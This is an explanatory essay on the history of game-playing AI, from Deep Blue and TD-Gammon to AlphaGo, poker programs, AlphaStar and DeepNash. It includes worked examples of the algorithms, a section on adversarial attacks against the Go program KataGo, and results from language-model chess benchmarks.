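Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, or 58%, and Heinz's formula gives a 95% range of roughly 19% to 98%. The formula is crude for so few games, but six games were clearly too few to show who was stronger. IBM declined another match and retired the machine. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a successor to the program Heinz had tested, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 while running on a personal computer. It examined about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Together with that year's ratings, this result is much better evidence that machines had passed the best humans.

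### The forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other founders of AI, predicted in a November 1957 address, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. The forecast was about thirty years too early. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects AI forecasts, the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level.

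Simon and Newell were right that a computer would match human experts at chess, but it did so by a method quite unlike theirs. Their chess program imitated the highly selective search of human players, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a strong player who had read about that program and laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

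David Levy, a Scottish International Master, had similar doubts, and in 1968 he bet McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, although the program drew one game and won another. *Chess and Informatics*, a lecture by a computer scientist who is also an International Master, describes that win as the first by a computer against a master. Beating Levy was a lower standard than Simon and Newell's, since he was far from world champion. He had claimed only that ten years was too short, and in 1989 Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

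Some forecasts were also too pessimistic. After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, the AI professor Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans. They needed only one, as he admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997). He had judged from the latest match, as Simon and Newell had judged from an early program. Thompson's forecast was better because he had measured how playing strength grew with computing power and could estimate how much more power was needed.

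### Whether chess was a good thing to study

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify the expensive computer time he was using for chess, called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly and what they learn applies to other species. Chess had exact rules and a huge store of recorded games. Its numerical ratings could also measure the progress of machines, according to an article in Dr. Dobb's.

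McCarthy liked the comparison but thought researchers had wasted the opportunity. After Deep Blue's win, he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He had already objected in a draft (McCarthy, 1989) that Deep Thought needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it beat.

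McCarthy complained that programmers had stopped trying to reproduce specific human abilities. One was recognising that a move resembles one already rejected in a similar position, and skipping it. An early Soviet program could do this, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times. People also split a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and analyse each part before considering how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He expected people to play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while programs of the existing kind could not search it deeply.

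Ensmenger reaches a similar conclusion from the history. He argues that brute-force search won tournaments and so drew AI researchers away from methods that might have applied more widely, while computer chess produced little fundamental theory. He traces the choice of chess partly to its prestige and its established culture of notation, clubs and tournaments. Tournament success did favour full-width search, but it is harder to show that the same people would have discovered something more useful without chess, and the record of selective programs in the 1960s gives little reason to assume so.

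The search methods were also useful outside chess. Chinook used alpha-beta search to win the checkers title, and Heinz lists experiments in checkers and Othello that copied Thompson's method of playing a program against a version of itself that searched less deeply. AlphaZero later combined tree search with a neural network. McCarthy himself named chess research that he considered good science, including work by Barbara Liskov. She showed that for some endgames, chess books teach how to tell whether one position is better than another rather than a step-by-step procedure for winning.

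McCarthy proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing, so that programs could win only through better ideas. He believed champion-level play was possible with far less computation than Deep Blue used, and Deep Fritz's win in 2006 supports him. But Deep Fritz examined millions of positions a second, while de Groot's master examined 44 positions. Its success did not reveal the human abilities McCarthy wanted to understand.

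### How well language models play

Language models should be counted separately from chess programs because they normally choose a move by generating text, without a search or evaluation function. In 2025, *LLM CHESS* tested more than 50 of them in full games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Shannon had played such an opponent and could generally checkmate it in four or five moves. Many of the models struggled to finish games or to win consistently. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did clearly better.

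In a full game, a model has to keep track of the pieces and choose a legal move every turn. If it had a 1% chance of choosing an illegal move each turn, about a third of its 40-move games would contain at least one. Error rates were far higher when the search company Kagi gave models 1,000 chess puzzles for its test *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024). GPT-4 Turbo solved 22.9% and proposed illegal moves in 16.3%, while Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2% and proposed illegal moves in 46.4%.

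*Chess Puzzles* (2025), a newer test from the research group Epoch AI, has a human baseline and consists of 100 positions from computer-generated games, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. Epoch removed most positions in which the answer was an obvious capture. The model receives each position as a line of text and submits one move. In December 2025, no frontier model reached 40%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64.0%, the best of 55 results according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Epoch released a revised version in October 2026 and no longer shows scores from the earlier one. It considers the two versions broadly similar but not exactly comparable.

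For the baseline, five players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, both scored 75%, but a player rated 2265 scored 50%. Together, the five succeeded in 57 of 99 valid attempts, or 58%. AI scores averaged 5.4 percentage points higher on the full set, so the players' puzzles were somewhat harder. Subtracting that difference from GPT-5.6 Sol's score gives about 59%, close to the players' average. The sample is too small for a firm comparison, and the players spent only a few minutes on each position.

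A model that solves puzzles at this level may still play whole games at a lower one. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, criticise existing chess tests of language models as narrow and ad hoc, which is one reason to keep puzzle scores separate from playing ratings. In Bhaskar and colleagues' October 2026 ratings, the best general-purpose model was still about 500 points below the median grandmaster on Lichess.

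Language models have come further at chess in the six years since 2020 than specialised programs did in their first six. In 1963, six years after Bernstein's program, no chess program had entered a human tournament. The language models had the advantage of vastly faster computers and training text that included records of human games.

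## Why did machines master backgammon and Othello before Go?

In the 1990s, machines matched the best players of checkers, backgammon, Othello and, by some measures, chess. Go took until 2016 or 2017. The usual explanation is that Go has too many positions to search. Another is that nobody could write a good evaluation function for it, so programs couldn't tell good positions from bad ones. Backgammon and Othello help to test these explanations, because backgammon also has too many possible rolls and moves per turn to search deeply, and Othello has far more positions than checkers.

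### A backgammon win with help from the dice

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 pieces each along a track. Landing on an opponent's lone piece sends it back to the start. A player may offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or give up the game.

Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University began a backgammon program, BKG, in 1974 to study evaluation without search. Berliner explained in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980) that two dice give 21 different rolls, and that a player can typically play each in about 20 ways. Every extra turn of look-ahead therefore multiplies the work by about 400. BKG did almost no searching and relied on its evaluation function.

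Berliner found that sudden jumps in the evaluation function caused serious errors. Suppose a chess program uses one formula for the middle game and another for the endgame. If exchanging rooks would switch it to the formula that rates its position lower, it may make a bad move just to avoid the exchange. Berliner called this the blemish effect and removed it by making the weights change smoothly as the game went on. He suspected that it had also held back Samuel's checkers program, whose signature tables allowed each feature only a handful of values. With the new method, BKG's score on a set of textbook problems rose from 45% to 66%.

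On 15 July 1979 in Monte Carlo, BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1, the first time a machine had beaten a reigning world champion at a board game. TIME reports that Berliner, the program's creator, put the win down to luck. He was more measured in his paper, but wrote that BKG had somewhat better dice and that Villa was "certainly the better player". The match lasted only five games, and Berliner thought a good intermediate player would win one that short about a third of the time. The 1979 result is therefore too weak to establish when machines matched human experts at backgammon.

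### How TD-Gammon learned

Gerald Tesauro of IBM first trained a neural network, Neurogammon, on games by human experts. It reached a strong intermediate level. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned from games against itself, using a method called temporal-difference learning. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described how it works. The network estimates the expected result of each position, and the program corrects earlier estimates towards later ones, much as Samuel's did. The later estimate comes from the position reached after the next move instead of from a search. The change in the network's weights w is

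Δw = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇Y_k

Here Y_t is the estimate at move t, and α is a small number that sets the size of each step. The gradient ∇Y_k measures how each weight affects the estimate at move k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier positions.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if the program simply stores a separate winning chance for every position, so that each gradient is 1 for that position's own entry and 0 for the rest. Suppose a game passes through positions A, B and C, with stored chances of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70. The step from B to C gives an error of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the update is:

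| Position | Old estimate | Change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 0.52 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.41 |

At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. A neural network uses the same weights for all positions, so each correction also changes the estimates for similar positions. This matters because backgammon has about 10^20 positions, and the program can never encounter most of them.

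TD-Gammon started with random weights and played both sides. Its early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. After 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the pieces played as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's handmade features, such as measures of how well a player is blocking the opponent, and the program became much stronger, so the best versions still used some human knowledge.

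Tesauro thought the dice had made self-play work unusually well. The rolls forced the program into varied positions, including ones it would not have chosen. In a game without chance, two copies of a program can settle into a narrow range of positions and develop a very poor strategy that seems to work only because neither copy exploits its weaknesses. Researchers had already seen such problems in checkers and Go. The dice also helped bring even random games to an end, so the program always received a result to learn from. Small changes to a backgammon position usually change the chances of winning only slightly, which makes those chances easier for a network to learn.

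The results against leading players improved quickly:

| Version | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Forty games are too few to separate players this close, since one doubled game can decide the total. Expert analysis is better evidence. Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played the last session, estimated that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best people, while BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, judged that TD-Gammon assessed positions far better than he did. Tournament players also gave up a standard way of playing certain opening rolls after TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another. Machines took about twenty years to match human experts at backgammon, counting from 1974 to the mid-1990s.

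### Othello

Othello players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

Counting discs during an Othello game is misleading, because a player with many discs often has few good moves left. Paul Rosenbloom's Iago, written at Carnegie Mellon around 1981, instead scored mobility and the number of discs that could no longer change colour. Rosenbloom called it world-championship level in 1982, but the program never played a title match. Later in the decade, Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan wrote Bill, which learned from example games how to combine its features.

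Michael Buro's Logistello relied much more on learning. It divided the board into overlapping patterns, such as rows, diagonals and corners. Each square is empty, black or white, so a line of eight squares has 3^8 = 6,561 possible arrangements. Logistello stored a value for each arrangement and added up the values of the patterns on the board. Buro fitted these values to millions of positions with known or estimated results, using separate values for different stages of the game. The tables resembled Samuel's, but they worked directly from the squares instead of a short list of features from human experts. Modern programs have gone further in the same direction, and *Compressing the Evaluation Function With Small-Scale Deep Learning on Othello* (Yamana and Hoshino, 2026) gives a typical size of 10 to 40 million parameters.

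In August 1997, three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the Othello program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. This was about 17 years after the first strong Othello programs, but that figure may overstate the time needed, because nobody had arranged a comparable match in the 1980s.

Deep search helped too, because an Othello player has only about ten moves to choose from. It also let researchers attempt to prove the result of perfect play, which Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reported is a draw. He collected about three million positions with 50 empty squares and chose 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove the draw. To check those predictions, he used a modified version of the strong Othello program Edax to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Edax examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total, which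 would have taken a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years at the speed Takizawa gives.

In November 2023 the blog Computational Complexity (2023) noted that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified the work. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, inspected Takizawa's changes and approved them in a forum thread, *Othello is solved (weakly)* (ernest, 2023). Takizawa also published his code and raw results so that others could repeat the whole computation, which is harder than checking the changes. The claim that Othello is a draw is credible but has less independent support than the checkers proof.

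Takizawa's proof, like the one for checkers, ensures only that a program following it from the start never loses. The program may still miss a win after an opponent's mistake. In *Semi-Strongly Solved*, Takizawa (2024) defined a stricter standard that requires the program to play perfectly after any mistake by its opponent, and met it for Othello on a 6 × 6 board.

### Why Go programs stayed weak

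Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the stones never move. A player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

Go stones are all alike, so counting them is a poor way to tell who is ahead. The outcome depends on which groups will survive, and stones far across the board can affect that. Albert Zobrist, who wrote the first Go program in 1968, used an influence function, in which each stone adds to its side's claim on nearby points. This gives a rough estimate of territory, but it can count a doomed group as an asset. Tesauro warned in 1995 that a Go program that judged positions by simply adding up values for stones on particular points might play worse than a human beginner.

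Handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, show the size of the gap. Each stone makes up for roughly one amateur rank.

| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | Martin Müller, strong amateur | 29 stones | Program lost |
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim MyungWan, professional | 9 stones | Program won |
| 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, professional | 4 stones | Program won |
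| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, professional | None | Program won 5–0 |

These are isolated games on very different computers, but together they show that most of the improvement came after 2006.

### Judging a position by playing it out

In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in his program Crazy Stone, which won the Go tournament on the small 9 × 9 board at that year's Computer Olympiad. The program judges a position by quickly playing many games from it to the end, with largely random moves, and counting how many it wins, so it needs no handwritten formula for judging positions. Random play is poor, but a side with a real advantage tends to win more of these games.

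The program must decide which moves deserve more games. A formula that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed for tree search in 2006 gives each move the score

w/n + c √(ln N / n)

where the program has tried the move n times and won w of those games, and N is the number of games from the current position. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves with few trials, and c sets its weight. With c = 1 and N = 100, three moves might have these scores:

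| Move | Games | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

One round then has four steps:

1. The program selects C, which has the highest score, and uses the same formula to pick the replies and further moves already in its tree.
2. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds that move to the tree.
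3. It plays the rest of the game quickly and finds out who won.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move it selected on the way.

If this game is a loss, C's record becomes 4 wins in 11 games and its score falls to 1.01. After four straight losses, its score would be 0.86 and the program would try B next. After thousands of rounds, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often. It mostly explores a few promising lines, but unlike the selective chess programs of the 1960s, it never permanently discards a move.

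### AlphaGo and its successors

By the early 2010s the best Go programs played at the level of strong amateurs. DeepMind's AlphaGo kept their tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from human games, and it predicted the actual move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved through self-play. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. The team trained it on about 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, because the network tended to memorise results when it trained on the very similar positions within a single game.

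AlphaGo's search gave each move a bonus of c × P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search had tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. With c = 1 and N = 100, an untried move with P = 0.30 gets a bonus of 3, and one with P = 0.001 gets 0.01. The search therefore spent almost no time on moves that strong players would never consider. To score a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.

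AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1. It then won 60 fast online games against leading professionals around New Year 2017 and beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 that May. The online games are the best evidence that it had passed the strongest humans, because luck could explain a win over three or five games. Machines took 48 or 49 years to master Go, counting from Zobrist's program.

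AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games. After three days of self-play it won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol, and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie, as AI Impacts reports. Go has no dice to vary the games, so the program added random noise to its choice of moves in training, as Tesauro had suggested for games without chance. Two months later DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used almost the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

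### Too many positions, or no way to judge them?

The table compares the five games. The count for backgammon includes the dice, and the figure for Go positions is an older estimate cited in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

| Game | Choices per turn | Positions | Machines matched the best players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | About 400 | 10^20 | Mid-1990s |
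| Checkers | 8–10 | 5 × 10^20 | 1994 |
| Othello | About 10 | 10^28 | 1997 |
| Chess | 30–40 | 10^43 | 1997–2006 |
| Go | About 250 | 10^172 | 2016–2017 |

The number of possible positions in a game is a poor predictor of when machines will master it. Othello has about 20 million times as many as checkers, but machines matched the best players of the two games only three years apart. The number of choices per turn matters because it limits how deep a program can search. Go has about 250 and chess about 35, so even with the best possible pruning, a 12-ply search takes about (250/35)^6, or 130,000, times as much work in Go. Making up that difference takes 17 doublings of computing power, or 34 years at one doubling every two years. At that rate, a Go program with an evaluation function as good as Deep Blue's would have reached Deep Blue's depth around 2031. AlphaGo won 15 years sooner because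 it didn't need to search every move.

Backgammon has an even larger branching factor than Go, yet TD-Gammon reached the top level while looking only two plies ahead. The comparison is imperfect because the dice also stop human players from planning far ahead. The 9 × 9 version of Go is a fairer test, with about 10^38 positions, fewer than chess, and at most 81 places to play. Programs still played it at an ordinary amateur level in 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's win, so size can't have been the main obstacle there.

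Monte Carlo search then made programs much stronger, although Go's rules and number of positions hadn't changed. This favours the evaluation explanation but doesn't settle it, because the method changed how programs searched as well as how they judged positions, and computers were also getting faster. Networks that play without any search give clearer evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, a strong free program, is about as good as one of Europe's hundred best players when it looks no moves ahead. A program with good enough judgement can therefore play Go very well without searching its enormous game tree.

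The large number of legal moves per turn in Go still explains why judging positions poorly did so much harm. A chess program could make up for a crude formula by searching deeply, but Go had too many possible moves for that to work.

### Strong programs with a blind spot

KataGo learns by self-play, like AlphaZero, and with search it is far stronger than any person in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting the researchers consider well above the best human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

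The attacker is a bad Go player and loses to amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. A human player can see the danger and avoid it.

People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the authors, learned it from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs.

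Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Each could stop or greatly weaken the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

| Defence | Highest reported win rate for a new attacker | Win rate when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training KataGo on examples of the attack | 92% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 90% | 42% |
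| A different type of neural network | 78% | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks still used a ring of stones, in shapes that look only slightly different to people. Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that expose its mistakes. Tesauro had described this problem in games without dice.

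KataGo is superhuman in normal games against people trying to play good Go, but not against an opponent who may look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. A single rating cannot describe both results. Under Elo's formula, the attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points, so the attacker should easily beat amateurs, yet it loses to them. A correct solution of a game rules out such a weakness. If Takizawa's proof holds, his Othello program cannot lose from the starting position, however strangely its opponent plays.

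## How long did card games, Scrabble and video games take?

In checkers, chess, Go, backgammon and Othello, both players can see the whole position and take turns. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and players of real-time video games act at the same time as their opponents. Hidden cards kept poker programs from matching human experts until 2017, about as long as it took in Go. Some video games took less than ten years, but researchers started on them late, reused methods from earlier games and sometimes simplified the rules.

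### Why hidden cards made poker difficult

A chess program can look for the best move in a position, but in poker there is often no single best action, because the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, either with an unbeatable hand or with a worthless one. The opponent must risk $100 to win $200. If more than a third of these bets are bluffs, the opponent profits by always calling, and if fewer are, the opponent does better by always folding. The opponent can't exploit a player who bluffs in exactly a third of them.

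Poker programs therefore usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Ordinary game-tree search can't find one, because it evaluates each position separately. Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out that the right strategy in one poker situation can depend on what the player would have done in situations that never came up.

The method that worked starts from regret matching. After each round, the program calculates the regret for each alternative action, which is how much better that action would have done against the opponent's actual choice. The program adds up each action's regrets over all rounds and then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

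The first two rounds below come from the rock-paper-scissors example that *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) uses to explain the method. The third is an invented continuation. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and each group of three numbers is in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Probabilities | Program plays | Opponent plays | New regrets | Total regrets |
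|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |

In round 1 the program played rock and lost. Paper would have drawn, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. After round 3 the totals are equal, so the program again chooses each action a third of the time.

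That is the equilibrium for this game, but the program reached it by chance and will soon leave it. An opponent who knew the method could exploit each swing. The program's average probabilities over all rounds do settle down, provided both players use the method. After four rounds the average still gives scissors about 42%, so the program needs many more rounds. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) states that in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, if neither player's average regret is above ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning the average strategy.

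Regret matching treats a complete plan for the game as one action, and poker has far too many plans to track. With ten decision points and three options at each, a player has 3^10 = 59,049 plans. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta published in 2007, keeps separate regrets for each decision point, so the same player needs only 30 running totals. A decision point is defined by everything the player can see, including their own cards and the betting so far. The method is called counterfactual because it weights each regret by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision point if the player were trying to reach it.

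### From fixed bets to six players

Researchers first applied the method to two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points. Polaris beat a team of professionals at it in 2008, and Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015. No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10^160 decision points. Programmers shrank it by treating similar hands as identical and rounding bets, so that a program might respond to a $101 bet as if it were $100. The resulting strategies had serious weaknesses. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that a specially designed opponent could beat four such programs by more than three big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

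DeepStack and Libratus closed these gaps by computing new strategies during the hand. DeepStack recalculated at every decision, looking a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of each possible hand after those actions. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played the early betting from a precomputed strategy and calculated a detailed strategy for the later betting during the hand. Each night it also added responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often that day.

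| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | A team of professionals | 80,000 | −91 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +492 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four leading specialists | 120,000 | +147 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | +48 |

Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin in the two-player game. DeepStack's opponents lost at about two-thirds of the rate of someone who folds every hand, which raises doubts about how hard they tried. Only 11 of the 33 finished their 3,000 hands, and only the top three won prizes. Against the 11 who finished, DeepStack's margin was 394, and it beat ten of them by a statistically significant amount. Moravčík and colleagues could use such short matches because they corrected for the luck of the cards, which cut the standard deviation of the results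 by 85%. Without the correction, the same precision would take about 44 times as many hands.

Libratus's match in January 2017 is the best end date for two-player no-limit poker. Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, note that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game. Libratus played four specialists, who were each guaranteed $20,000 and shared another $120,000 according to how well they played. It beat all four. If the hands were independent, the chance of so large a margin between equal players was about 0.0002.

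Pluribus extended the result to six players, where the equilibrium guarantee no longer applies. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Pluribus's opponents came from a group of 15 professionals who had each won at least $1 million in tournaments. The margin of 48 had a standard error of 25, so the 95% range runs from about −1 to 97. The evidence that Pluribus was better is good but much weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

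The start date for poker is less clear. The earliest poker program Brown and Sandholm cite is Donald Waterman's, from 1970, which learned rules for betting. Nicolas Findler published a long study of poker programs in 1977. The Alberta group, which included Jonathan Schaeffer of the Chinook project, described its program Loki in 1998. Counting from these dates to 2017 gives 47, 40 or 19 years. For poker as a whole, 47 years is the better figure, because the early programs did aim to play poker. They played draw poker, however, which is a reason to count from 1998 for Texas hold'em.

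### Scrabble

Scrabble players also hide their tiles, but programs played well without equilibrium calculations. Stuart Shapiro and Howard Smith described a Scrabble program in 1977, and Brian Sheppard began Maven in the 1980s. A program can store the full dictionary and find every legal play in a fraction of a second, while even champions sometimes miss a word. This makes it a strong opponent even if it only chooses the highest-scoring play.

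Maven improved on this by simulation. For each promising play, it drew random racks for the opponent from the unseen tiles, played the next few turns and averaged the difference in score. Suppose one play scores 30 points but opens a valuable square, so the simulated replies average 38. If another play scores 24 and the replies average 27, it is better by 5 points. Random racks are a reasonable guess because Scrabble players rarely bluff and their plays reveal only a little about their remaining tiles. Once the bag is empty, each player can work out the other's tiles, so ordinary search is enough.

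In 1998 Maven beat Adam Logan, a former North American champion, by 9 games to 5. If the two had been equally strong, Maven would still have done at least that well about one time in five. In 2006 Quackle, a free program that also simulates racks, beat the former world champion David Boys 3–2, which is even weaker evidence. The programs' complete vocabulary and accurate simulation are better reasons to believe they had passed the best people. If machines caught up in 1998, Scrabble took them 21 years.

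### What counted as human level on Atari games

In 2013 DeepMind trained a neural network to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, using only the screen image and the score. It beat an experienced player at three of them. In 2020 DeepMind's *Agent57* passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger set.

The human benchmark was not the best score anyone had achieved. For the 2015 version of the test, DeepMind used a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 games of at most five minutes. Researchers put an agent's result on a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%:

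100 × (agent's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

In the game Alien, random play scores about 228 points and the human benchmark is about 7,128. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion frames of play, which is 42% of the way from random play to the human benchmark. After 90 billion frames, which would take 48 years at the console's 60 frames per second, it scored 252,890, or about 3,660% on the same scale. The newer agent in that paper scored 41,049 after only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

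The margin was much smaller in Skiing, where Agent57 averaged −4,203 against the benchmark's −4,337, a lead of 134 points with a reported uncertainty of 608. The claim that it beat people at every game therefore depends on one lead that was smaller than its uncertainty. Researchers took seven years to build a program that matched a tester with little practice on all 57 games, but that doesn't give a date for matching the best players.

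### Dota 2 and StarCraft

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and each player controls one character. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a leading professional at a one-against-one version. A year later, OpenAI Five, which controlled all five characters on a team, lost to two professional teams. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, 2–0.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues then opened the system to the public for four days (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game. Twenty-nine teams beat it. These results are stronger evidence than the two games against OG, though four days gave people little time to look for weaknesses like the one in KataGo.

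The system played a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes, which reduces the number of possible five-hero teams from about 168 million to 6,188. The rules also excluded items that let a player control several units at once, and handwritten code decided which items to buy. The network received the game's data directly, so it had all the visible information at once, while a person has to click around the map. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 for a typical human, but they had no reliable data for professional players. OpenAI never published a comparable result with all the heroes, so the full game is still an unfinished case.

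StarCraft players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with most of the map hidden. Michael Buro, who wrote the Othello program Logistello, called for research on such games in 2003. An annual StarCraft competition for programs began in 2010. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat each of two professionals 5–0 at StarCraft II.

Players objected to how AlphaStar had won. It didn't have to move a camera around the map as people do, so it could direct several battles at once. DeepMind replied that it took fewer actions per minute on average than a professional. But during battles, when speed matters most, it had short bursts of more than 1,000 precise actions a minute. In January 2019 a new version that had to use the camera lost a live game to one of the professionals AlphaStar had beaten.

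DeepMind then limited AlphaStar to the camera view and to 22 actions in any five seconds. That October it reported that the restricted version ranked above 99.8% of active players on the public server with each of the game's three races. Removing the advantages had taken about nine months, which suggests that they made only a small difference to the total time. AlphaStar reached a high professional level, but DeepMind did not show that it was better than the best human player. StarCraft took nine years counting from the 2010 competition, though AI Impacts estimates about twenty years for progress from beginner to that level.

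### Stratego

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can't see the rank of an opposing piece until it attacks or is attacked. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so the methods used for poker needed too much computation.

Self-play can also go round in circles in such games. A program that plays mostly rock trains its copy to play paper, which then trains the first to play scissors, and so on. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, prevented this by penalising the network for moving away from a reference strategy. Once play settled, they made the new strategy the reference and repeated the process. Their program, DeepNash, won 42 of 50 ranked games on the largest Stratego website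 and reached third place. Earlier programs had been competing since at least 2007 without getting beyond amateur level.

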